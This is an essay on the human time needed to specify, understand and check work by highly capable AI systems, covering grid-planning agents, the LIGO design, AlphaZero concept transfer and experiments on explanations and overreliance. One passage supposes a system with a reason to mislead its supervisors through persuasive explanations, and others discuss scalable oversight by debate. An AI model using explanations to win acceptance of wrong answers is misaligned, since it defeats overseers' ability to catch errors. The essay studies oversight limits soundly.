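# The cost of explanation between highly capable AI systems and people, as a limit on trade and oversight

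## What it costs to explain something to someone who knows less

Explanation cost is the time and other resources that two parties spend on stating a task and on conveying, understanding and checking the reasoning behind the work. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have always faced it with their clients. It matters most where the capability gap, the difference in knowledge or reasoning ability between the two parties, is wide. People want both to exchange work with highly capable AI systems and to supervise them, and explanation cost affects both. Economists have written mostly about the exchange, and AI safety researchers mostly about the supervision.

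In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a framework in which AI agents (language models that act, read the results and act again) plan what a region should add to its grid by a given year. For each scenario, people supply the demand, weather, existing plants, costs and a ceiling on emissions. The agents set limits on what the plan may include. One simulator calculates the cheapest investments and a year of hourly operation within those limits, and another tests voltages and currents on sample local lines. The agents revise the design and decide when to stop. All forty runs, covering five electricity systems in four countries, ended with a plan that passed every built-in check.

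In all four runs, the agents planned about 120 gigawatts of wind power and no batteries for Brazil in 2035. The published national plan has about 50 gigawatts of wind power and 6.6 gigawatts of batteries. Some of the gap may come from different assumptions about plant retirements, available technologies and delivery dates, and the comparison doesn't show whether Brazil's planners could have found the same design themselves.

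Suppose, though, that a later AI system proposed a redesign that the grid's own engineers could not have devised. The grid company would be the principal, the party that wants the work and must decide whether to accept it, and the AI system would be the expert. The company would face four separate costs before it could sensibly build anything.

### From the machine's plan to a person's decision

Somebody has to write a task specification, which describes what the principal wants in enough detail for another party to do the work. Lee and colleagues had to assemble data on existing power plants, transmission limits and demand for each region, and choose substitutes where operators published nothing. For Brazil, they used a published figure for all greenhouse gases as a proxy for power plants' direct carbon dioxide emissions. They count preparing data and interpreting sources among the "essential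 expert contributions" that remain.

Language models make part of this easier. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) lists requests that engineers struggle to write as optimisation problems but can easily put in ordinary words, such as finding the weakest transmission corridor under stress. But engineers can still ask for the wrong thing. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn argues that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. An engineer who has never heard of a particular kind of failure will not ask for a grid that avoids it.

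Next comes the work of putting the machine's reasoning into terms a person can use. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes a physics design that experts had missed. The physicist Rana Adhikari used software first written by Mario Krenn to look for improvements to LIGO, the American gravitational-wave detector. The early outputs were too tangled for anyone to read, and the researchers had to find a way to clean them up before any idea emerged.

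Even the cleaned-up design baffled the researchers, and understanding it, the third cost, took months. The software had added a three-kilometre ring that circulates the light before it leaves the instrument. The ring apparently uses a theoretical principle that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimates that the idea would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive had it been used from the start. In the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, Krenn says "the task of humans is to understand what the machine has done" and expects this work to become a prominent part of science.

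The fourth cost is checking, which can be separate from absorbing. When similar software proposed an unfamiliar way to entangle particles of light, Krenn was convinced it was wrong. His team confirmed the design with a separate mathematical analysis, and a group in China later built the experiment and found that it worked.

In the grid study, programs checked the plans, so no person had to understand a plan for it to pass. During one search on the Texas grid, removing a line upgrade cut annual cost by 0.22% but caused three hours of low voltage. The simulator flagged the fault and the agents put the upgrade back. This saves human attention, but only on what the simulators cover. They use simplified local networks and leave out construction schedules, financing and permits. Engineers would have to examine all of that themselves, along with what happens when a major line fails. *Orchestrating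 Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) therefore makes adoption depend on whether experts can understand, correct and validate what such systems do, and calls for explicit human approval of critical actions.

In mathematics, a proof can be checked without anyone reading it. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) describes libraries of formal proofs that AI agents maintain and computers check. Checking then takes very little effort, but the library grows faster than anyone can read it. It becomes unclear what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read.

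Some errors will slip past any practical amount of checking, and how much harm they cause depends on what people do next. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) uses "verification debt" to mean the liability that builds up when someone carries an unresolved AI contribution into a later claim or decision. Each further step that relies on the contribution makes an error more damaging and the original basis harder to reconstruct. A mistake in a grid plan does no harm while the plan sits unused, but it becomes expensive once the company has bought land and ordered transformers.

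### The sum, with numbers

These items fit into one line of bookkeeping. It is a device for keeping the costs apart, and no one has estimated it as a whole:

**net gain = value of the work − cost of doing it − (specifying + conveying + absorbing + checking) − expected loss from uncaught errors**

The expected loss is the chance that an error gets through multiplied by the damage it would do. As an example with invented figures, suppose an AI designs a network change worth $100,000 for a small utility whose engineers' time costs $100 an hour. The engineers spend 160 hours specifying the job, 40 putting the output into usable form, 200 studying it and 240 checking it. There is still a 5% chance of an error that would cost $200,000.

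| Thousands of dollars | Full study and checking | Same, with free machine labour | No study or checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the work | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Doing the work | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Specifying | −16 | −16 | −16 |
| Conveying | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Absorbing | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Checking | −24 | −24 | 0 |
| Expected loss from uncaught errors | −10 | −10 | −80 |
| **Net gain** | **24** | **26** | **−2** |

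Free machine labour adds only $2,000, because the machine was a small part of the cost. Skipping the study and the checks saves $44,000 in engineers' time, but in the last column the chance of an uncaught error rises to 40%, which wipes out the whole gain. With a more reliable system that chance might rise only to 10%, and skipping the checks would then be the better choice. The right amount of checking therefore depends on the system's error rate, which may be expensive for the utility to measure.

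The sum also treats each job separately. An engineer who has spent 200 hours understanding one unfamiliar design will probably read the next one faster, so some of those hours shouldn't be counted against the first job.

### Who pays

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as assigning a task and transferring authority, responsibility and accountability along with it. The definition also requires clear specifications and some way of establishing trust. The framework covers AI agents that delegate to people as well as to other agents. The burden of explanation depends on who is explaining what to whom.

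When a person instructs an AI system, the person has to do the work of specifying the task. Reading takes the system little effort. Over the forty grid runs, the models read about 90 million tokens (fragments of words), counting repeats, which is more than any planning office could read. A vague instruction saves the person time at first, but someone often has to spend time later working out whether the result answers the question.

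An AI system might also instruct a person, such as a technician who surveys a substation for it. The system has to write instructions that the technician can follow, and then wait. The technician spends hours reading and asking questions, and the technician's employer pays for those hours. This arrangement can make sense even if the system is better at everything, because under comparative advantage a task should go to the party that gives up least elsewhere by doing it. If an hour of the system's design work is worth $10,000, the system should not spend that hour on a survey that a person could do for $300. The gain has to exceed the transaction cost, which is the cost of arranging and policing an exchange, apart from the price. The writer Katja Grace (2023) attributes the absence of trade between people and ants to this sort of barrier, an inability to communicate.

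When an AI system justifies its work to a person, the person has to absorb the explanation and check it. The AI can do much of the explaining, though Adhikari's team had to do a good deal of it themselves. Uncaught errors may harm people outside the arrangement, such as customers in a blackout who had no say in how carefully anyone checked the plan. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. These methods usually aim to reduce how much the person must read. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two AI systems that debate a large code change until they reach one narrow dispute about a software library, which a human judge then settles instead of reviewing the whole change.

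How the costs are split affects how much checking happens. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a worker who can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI system, or pass it on and verify the result. The paper's model closely resembles the sum above. It has terms for the benefit of success, the loss from failure and the costs of execution, checking and correction, but none for specifying, conveying or absorbing.

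In their sample case the AI system succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. For a worker who cannot spot the system's errors, passing the task on is worth 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1. Doing it by hand is worth 4.5 minus the worker's own effort, so the worker passes it on if that effort exceeds 1.4. The employer gets 4.9 from the delegated version and would have got at least 6 from the manual one. The worker need not be lazy or mistaken to delegate, because they lose only half as much as the employer when the task fails. Huang and colleagues also prove that behaviour changes abruptly in such models, so a slight difference in skill at verification can move a worker from careful review to none.

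### One pool of hours

A firm that buys work from an AI system needs people to specify, understand and check it. A regulator or developer that wants to keep such a system under control needs people to do much the same things, and often needs the same experts. The thesis to test is that trade and oversight draw on the same scarce human hours, and that these hours do not get cheaper even as machines do. If so, cheaper AI labour would increase the amount of work that needs human attention without increasing the hours people have for it.

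Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, come closest to saying this directly. They compare the cost to automate, which falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, with the cost to verify, which is bounded by human time. They argue that the widening gap between the two limits economic value and encourages firms to deploy systems that nobody has verified. Their evidence is a theoretical model, which shows how the limit would work but not how large it is. On oversight, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, assume that human time is typically among the most expensive resources and measure the burden of oversight by how much a judge must inspect. The claim that the two activities compete for the same pool of hours is an inference from combining these literatures.

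Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports an argument that as AI systems become more reliable, people need sharply higher pay per hour to keep checking them consistently. Managers may then rationally choose to skip the check or delay adopting the better system.

A more capable system may also be better at explaining, which casts doubt on this argument. In the utility example, an explanation good enough to halve the time spent absorbing and checking it would add $22,000 to the net gain, eleven times as much as free machine labour adds. The months that Adhikari's team spent on the LIGO design are only weak evidence against this possibility, because that software optimised layouts and could not describe in words why they worked. A system that could answer questions might have shortened the job considerably.

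People can also learn more from machines than the size of the gap suggests. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had taught itself to play far better than any person. Four top grandmasters then improved at solving positions built around those concepts. But these players were already among the best in the world, and they needed researchers to extract the concepts for them. Grace adds that useful trade may need only a few shared concepts, so an AI system might deal profitably with people who could never follow most of its thinking. This argument applies less to oversight, because a supervisor has to judge the parts that are hard to follow.

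Evidence from 2026 on whether capable systems write for human readers is mixed. *Lean Census* (2026) found a median proof length of 22 to 49 tokens in AI-generated libraries of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, against 10 to 17 in libraries written by people. The mathematician Terence Tao, cited in *A software infrastructure proposal*, observes that agents tend to write much longer proofs than a person would and rarely work out on their own how to reorganise them to be readable. But length is an imperfect measure of how hard a proof is to read, because the AI-generated Lean proofs also state more intermediate facts, which could make individual steps easier to follow.

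One worker's account supports both the thesis and the doubt. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) reports that AI now often does in minutes what used to take hours, yet puts the overall productivity gain at around 50%. The main reason given is that AI is still poor at some parts of the work, a lack of capability that may be temporary. But dynomight also holds that doing mathematics includes understanding it, which limits the pace however good the AI becomes. Dynomight expects that the work could go much faster before a person reached that limit. To keep explanation from limiting trade and oversight, better explanations would have to cut the human hours in each job about as fast as cheaper machines multiply the jobs.

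## Why explanations are slow, and what people learn from them

One reason explanations are slow is that the explainer often doesn't know where to start. A biologist explaining protein folding to a computer scientist might spend an hour on amino acids before learning that the listener already understands energy minimisation, which would have been a better starting point. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, use a similar example to build a mathematical model of explanation as a search for common ground.

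### The search for a shared concept

The explainer in the model has N_R concepts. One of them is the target, which the listener doesn't know, and the listener knows N_K of the others. At each step the explainer tries one concept. The explanation succeeds as soon as the listener recognises one, because the explainer can then connect it to the target.

The explainer has no idea which concepts the two of them share. In the simplest version every concept also connects directly to every other, so the explainer can try them in any order. The search is then like turning over cards from a shuffled pack of N_R − 1. The N_K shared cards divide the remaining N_R − 1 − N_K cards into N_K + 1 stretches, counting the one before the first shared card and the one after the last. On average these stretches are equally long. The explainer has to get through the first stretch and then turn over one more card,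 so the expected number of steps is

**(N_R − 1 − N_K) / (N_K + 1) + 1 = N_R / (N_K + 1)**

| Explainer's concepts (N_R) | Shared concepts (N_K) | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 100 |

If an explainer learns ten times as much while the common ground stays the same, the explanation takes ten times as many steps. Truong and colleagues conclude that the expertise that makes an AI system valuable also makes its decisions harder to explain. But if the common ground grows roughly in proportion, as it does between the first and last rows, the explanation takes no longer than before.

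Language models learn largely from human writing, so much of what they know is familiar to someone, though any one listener may know little of it. Even a system that learns without human examples can develop some human ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could find many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a game played by people.

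The first few shared concepts matter most. With a stock of 1,000, going from nine shared concepts to 19 saves 50 steps, while going from 99 to 199 saves only five. A listener who knows almost nothing about a field might therefore benefit from a short course in it before asking for a specific explanation.

### When it makes sense to give up

Explaining takes both parties' time, and at some point they should stop. In the model, success brings them a benefit B, and they try again only if B times the chance of success is worth more than the time another attempt would take. Neither knows how many concepts they share, so each failure is a sign that they share fewer than they had hoped.

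Suppose they start by thinking that every amount of overlap, from none to complete, is equally likely. The first attempt has a one in two chance of working. After one failure, the next attempt has a one in three chance, after two failures one in four, and so on. If success is worth $1,000 and each attempt costs $150 in time, they should give up after five failures, because another attempt would bring in only $143 on average.

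But if the explainer has 1,000 concepts and the two of them share only nine, there is about a 96% chance that five attempts will all miss. They will usually give up even though a good explanation exists, and given what they know, they will be right to. The paper's main result is that explanation can fail between two honest and motivated parties who communicate perfectly and have knowledge in common.

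How long an explainer should keep trying depends on how sure they are of what they share with the listener. Truong and colleagues simulated an explainer who had 300 concepts and expected to share about ten of them. When the explainer was fairly sure of that number, the value of another attempt rose at first, because each failure left fewer concepts to try. When the explainer was unsure, the value fell from the start.

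A listener who gets no explanation can still accept the conclusion on trust. Truong and colleagues regard this as second best, because people who haven't connected a new idea to what they already know cannot adapt it or pass it on well. They still expect people to always need such trust, and suggest that AI systems earn it through a record of reliable work in a particular field, as calculators have. Trust of this kind may be enough for someone who buys routine work, but it is less useful to a supervisor, whose job includes finding out whether the system deserves it.

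### A better guess about the listener

Some of the model's assumptions make explaining look too easy. The listener accepts any chain of links from the shared concept to the target, however long. Of the four costs of explanation, the model includes conveying but leaves out absorbing and checking. It also lets the explainer jump between any two concepts, whereas real knowledge has far fewer connections.

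The assumption of a blind search has the opposite effect, and it matters more. A teacher meeting a new class doesn't try concepts at random. If the explainer could narrow the 999 candidates to a shortlist of 20 that included all nine shared ones, the expected number of steps would fall from 100 to about two, and the size of the explainer's whole stock of concepts would hardly matter. Asking questions also helps, since an explainer who learns that the listener has studied calculus can identify dozens of shared concepts at once. The model therefore shows what happens when the explainer cannot tell what the listener knows, but it doesn't establish that people will always have to fall back on trust.

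The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems can tell what people will find hard. The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand* reports on a test in which researchers from several American universities asked more than 20 language models, including GPT-5, to estimate how hard exam questions would be for people. Models that could answer the questions easily were poor judges of which ones students would struggle with.

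Predicting how hard a whole population will find a written question is different from teaching one student who can reply. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), an exploratory trial in British classrooms, compared fixed hints with interactive tutoring, either by a person or by an AI tutor called LearnLM. Among students who had needed help and then went on to the next topic the same day, those who had interactive tutoring of either kind carried more over to the new topic than those who had only read hints. The analysis gave a 93.6% probability that LearnLM did better on this measure than human tutors alone. These results are encouraging for explanation through conversation, but school topics come in a known order and teachers know the usual misunderstandings, whereas an AI system explaining a new idea in physics would have neither to guide it.

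There is also direct evidence that building on what a listener already understands helps. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) taught people how an AI system predicted one thing, such as the risk of heart disease, and then something related, such as the risk of diabetes. Being overweight counts towards both, but chest pain is a stronger sign of heart disease. People understood the second kind of prediction best when the explanation presented it as a modification of the first, though they also found these explanations more mentally demanding than the alternatives.

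### Knowledge that is hard to move

Some knowledge is slow to convey even when the explainer knows where to begin. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot put into words. A cyclist can keep a bicycle upright without being able to say how, and a learner has to practise.

Truong and colleagues leave tacit knowledge out of their model and argue that machines can articulate it. That is doubtful for current AI systems. A neural network's skill is stored in a huge set of numbers, and a language model that gives reasons for an answer isn't necessarily describing how it reached the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, make this point about the explanations chatbots give by default. Such an explanation offers support for the answer, which may be all the user needs, but doesn't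 let the user inspect the process that produced it.

The economist Eric von Hippel described a related problem in a 1994 article on "sticky information". He defined stickiness as the cost of moving a piece of information to a given place in a form that a given person can use. The same fact can be harder to pass to a newcomer than to a colleague. Von Hippel argued that when information is sticky, it often makes sense to move the work to the people who hold it. An engineer who has looked after a stretch of power line for thirty years may find it quicker to redraw part of a plan than to write down everything the planner would need to know. With AI systems, information can be sticky on both sides, because the engineer's knowledge of the line is hard to write down and the machine's reasons for its design are hard to take in.

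Reading speed limits how quickly people can absorb a written explanation. In a 2019 review of 190 studies, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 10,000-word explanation takes at least 42 minutes to absorb, however quickly a machine wrote it. But people rarely absorb difficult material that fast. The engineers in the earlier utility example, who spent 200 hours studying a design, could have read almost three million words in that time. They would have spent most of those hours working out what the material meant, and a clearer explanation could greatly reduce that time before reading speed became the limit.

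### Teaching a machine's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero has no language, so everything it knows about chess is tacit. This makes it a demanding test of whether people can learn from a machine that plays far better than they do. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment with four grandmasters and shows how much work it took to find something to teach them.

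AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring how the game might continue. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for the simplest pattern in the network's internal activity that was consistently stronger along the preferred continuation. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept and collected chess positions that illustrated it.

The researchers next checked whether another machine could learn the concept. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A further test kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did, and it eliminated 27.1% of those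 left. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both stages. Some or many of the original candidates were already well known or applied to only a single position, so failing a stage doesn't mean that a concept was beyond human understanding.

Each grandmaster then studied three or four concepts, with four positions for each. They first tried to find the best move unaided, then saw the same positions with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers never named the concepts or explained them in words.

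| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's play | Correct afterwards, on new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

One concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned involves giving up material for a long-term advantage. In one position the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparent waste of time drew Black's pawn forward and weakened the protection around Black's king, so White could later sacrifice its queen safely. The grandmaster solved none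 of the four positions for this concept at first and two of the four new ones afterwards.

The earlier version of the paper gives more detail on other cases, where learning failed. One concept involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster who had understood the general plan still rejected AlphaZero's move in the final test, because it seemed to let the opponent stay ahead on material. Schut and colleagues also noticed that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments during that test but then chose a different one. They suspect that the players had grasped the new idea but still trusted their old habits more.

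The experiment is too small to show how much people can learn this way. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's play, and the new positions may have been easier than the old ones. The players may also have become more willing to consider strange moves in general, though Schut and colleagues think this less likely in people whose job is to look for such moves. An ordinary player would also have far less in common with AlphaZero than these four grandmasters did.

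A language model might be able to do the teaching itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model could give examples of an unfamiliar chess concept and quiz the learner to find out what they had missed. A final test would measure how well the learner recognised the concept in new positions. This would replace the blind search in Truong and colleagues' model with a guided one, but it would take a lot of the learner's time.

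In the chess experiment, an answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This standard is reasonable for chess, where AlphaZero is known to be stronger than any person. It would be a bad test for most AI advice, because someone who always agreed with the system would get full marks.

### Explanations that make people agree

Most people who take advice from AI systems are deciding whether to accept an answer that comes with some reasons, not trying to learn a new concept. Researchers call accepting a wrong answer "overreliance". Much of the work on explanation was motivated by the hope that people would notice a system's bad reasons if they could see them.

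Early experiments seemed to support this, since people made better decisions when the system explained its answers. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI systems in those experiments were much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people defer to the system would therefore have raised their scores, whether or not they understood its reasons. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 51.1% right, the AI system alone got 87.0%, and people with the system's help got 74.6%.

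Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as their participants. One task was to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's answer and how confident it was were right 89% of the time. Also highlighting the words that had influenced the system made no significant difference (88%). Nor did explanations make a significant difference for book reviews or for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, even though experts had written the explanations for the logic questions. For the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

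A confidence score is a cue, meaning evidence about how far to trust a source rather than about the question itself. In these experiments, it helped as much as an explanation and took less time to read.

Those explanations came from people or older kinds of AI system. Modern language models write much more fluently, but the basic result has held up. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from language models. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. People who got an explanation also felt more confident and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

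Links to sources and contradictions within an explanation did make people less likely to accept wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. Both links and contradictions gave people something they could check without knowing the subject. But contradictions help only while models still make them, and a more capable system might well give a consistent explanation for a wrong answer.

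*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on style. It asked 320 people to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations made people more accurate. People followed the model more often when they saw a neutral explanation, and a further analysis suggested that their acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as their acceptance of right ones.

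People who saw the extremely persuasive explanations also took much longer to respond on average, although their times varied widely. The timer started only once the whole text had appeared on the screen, so these times exclude the reading people had already done.

An explanation that makes people accept more of a system's answers can both help trade and harm oversight. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and an explanation leads people to accept ten more of every 100 right answers and ten more of every 100 wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they will accept 95 more right ones and five more wrong ones. A company that buys routine work would gain from this unless a wrong answer did more than 19 times as much harm as a right one did good. A supervisor whose job is to catch wrong answers would do worse with the explanation, and worse still if the system had a reason to mislead.

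### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

People may have good reasons for not studying an explanation closely. If checking it takes as much effort as doing the task, they gain nothing by checking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort against the likely benefit. They suggested that explanations had not reduced overreliance in earlier experiments because they saved so little effort.

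Five studies with 731 people tested this using mazes. Participants chose which of four exits was the real way out, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze. When the system was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

Highlighting the path made no difference to overreliance in small or medium-sized mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong answers. Solving a maze that size is hard, but tracing the highlighted path is much easier. When the researchers gave the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which took more effort to use, people accepted as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation.

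The researchers then made the mistakes more obvious by changing the colour of the path after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This fits the idea that people choose how carefully to check, and it suggests that an employer could get more careful checking by paying for it.

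Mazes are an unusually favourable case, because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer contained a visible error, such as a path through a wall. An AI system that wrongly recommends a medical treatment or a new power line can give a convincing explanation with no visible error. Training models to support their answers with reasoning that people can check is an attempt to make errors visible in more tasks.

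An experiment with a newer model suggests that ordinary written explanations can sometimes do this. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also used LSAT questions, with 80 participants and answers from GPT-5, whose accuracy was fixed at 60%. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw GPT-5's explanation, the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study, or the probability the model gave each option.

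| What people saw with the answer | Accepted the model's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

GPT-5's explanations helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones. The people who received them were the only group that did better than the model alone. This result is the best evidence in these experiments that a more capable system can explain itself more usefully, and it counts against the view that explanations only make people more trusting.

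These results call for caution because each group had only 20 people. The expert explanations were also at most two sentences long, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5 explains better than an expert who can write more. Even with GPT-5's help, people left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

The benefit also disappeared when Cohen and colleagues switched to visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. People got 24.6% right on their own and between 53.5% and 60.5% with help from an AI system. Adding an explanation to the system's answer made no significant difference. In a separate study, 27 people worked through similar puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the system's answer and was 48.8% after they saw its explanation, but the explanation made them more confident.

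This pattern may arise because some explanations are harder to check than others. Readers can compare a written argument about an LSAT question with the question itself, which is also in words. To check a written description of a visual pattern, they have to translate it back into shapes, as people did with written directions through a maze. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, no explanation could have made checking easy, because the facts about a student's background aren't enough to determine whether the student passed. This is only a plausible reading, since none of these experiments directly compared the tasks in this way. As of November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the findings on explanations and reliance as conflicting.

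### Finding out whether the advice was right

People might also use explanations better once they had some experience of when a system's reasons are sound, but most experiments give them little chance to gain it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI systems. The typical study was a single session of about 30 questions with no practice, and only ten of the 74 included any feedback on which answers were correct.

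Berger and colleagues compared how well people and AI systems performed as a team with how well the better of the two performed alone. When people got explanations without feedback, the team did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, but the range of uncertainty runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no benefit. Only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, compared with 148 for explanations alone.

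These comparisons are between different studies, and none of the 74 tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some people and withholding it from others. Explanations also don't always help when people get feedback. Participants in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues were told after each question whether they had been right, and the explanations didn't improve their accuracy. They may have learned when to trust the system from its record alone.

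Feedback also requires somebody to know the right answer soon enough for people to learn from it. An experimenter can give the answer to an LSAT question immediately. Planners who approve a power grid for 2035 will wait years to see how it performs, and they may never find out how a rejected design would have done. They could practise on past decisions whose results are known, but an AI system's most valuable proposals may be the ones least like anything in the past.

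## How expert and client share the effort of explaining

A client probably learns little if the expert explains carelessly or the client barely reads the explanation, however hard the other side works. In *Modes of Communication*, the economists Dewatripont and Tirole (2004) therefore treat explanation as joint work, in which each side decides how hard to try and bears the burden of its own effort. Truong and colleagues assumed in their model of the search for shared concepts that both sides were motivated, whereas Dewatripont and Tirole try to explain that motivation.

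Dewatripont and Tirole give the example of a new theorem with a thirty-page proof. A reader who has one minute, or who knows little mathematics, gets almost nothing from the proof and can only ask whether its author is competent and careful. A mathematician with a week to spare and a well-written text can find out whether the theorem is true. Economists had mostly studied claims that nobody can check and facts that anyone can check without effort. Dewatripont and Tirole argue that information often falls between these extremes, and that how easily it can be checked depends on the work of both writer and reader.

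### Two efforts, multiplied

In the model, x is the effort the expert puts into explaining and y is the effort the client puts into following. Both run from 0 to 1, and the chance that the client understands is

**p = xy**

If the chance that the client understands is the expert's effort multiplied by the client's, then efforts of 0.5 and 0.4 give a 20% chance. If either effort is zero, the client learns nothing. Extra effort by one side also raises the chance more when the other side is trying harder.

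The expert wants the client to adopt a proposal and gains s if that happens. The client gains r if the proposal is good and loses money if it is bad. Before hearing any explanation, the client puts the chance that it is good at α. Understanding the explanation tells the client which it is. A client who won't adopt the proposal without understanding it will therefore adopt it with probability αxy. Each side raises its effort until a little more would cost as much as it is likely to bring in:

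**S′(x) = y × αs** for the expert

**R′(y) = x × αr** for the client

S′(x) and R′(y) are the costs of slightly more effort. Neither side gains from making an effort unless the other does too, so there is always another possible outcome, in which the expert doesn't explain and the client doesn't listen.

An invented example, which isn't in the paper, shows how this works. A client thinks a proposal is as likely to be good as bad. A good one would bring the client $2,000 and a bad one would lose the same amount, so adopting it blind gains nothing on average. The expert gets $2,000 if the client adopts it. Effort costs the expert $1,250 × x³/3 and the client, who knows less, $5,000 × y³/3. The two conditions become 1,250x² = 1,000y and 5,000y² = 1,000x, or

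**x² = Ay and y² = Bx, with A = 0.8 and B = 0.2**

A and B are each side's expected stake ($1,000) divided by its effort cost. Multiplying the two equations gives x²y² = ABxy, so the client's chance of understanding is p = AB = 0.16, or 16%.

Now suppose explaining is no burden for an AI system and it explains as well as possible, so that x = 1. The client's condition becomes y² = 0.2, which makes both y and p about 0.45. The chance of understanding nearly triples, but the client still fails to understand more often than not, because listening is as much of a burden as before. If listening were no burden but explaining still were, the chance would be 0.89.

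In the model, though, the client's costs depend on the client's ability and on how much background the client shares with the expert. If a short course in the subject halved the client's cost of effort, free explanation would raise the chance to 63%.

The result also depends on multiplying the efforts, so even a perfect explanation can't make up for a client who makes little effort. Dewatripont and Tirole also analyse a version in which the chance depends on x + y, so a better explanation can replace some of the client's work, and one that takes the expert no effort might leave the client with little to do. Multiplication seems to fit a thirty-page proof better, while addition may suit a simple recommendation if the expert can point to the one fact that settles it.

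### How a conversation starts or stops

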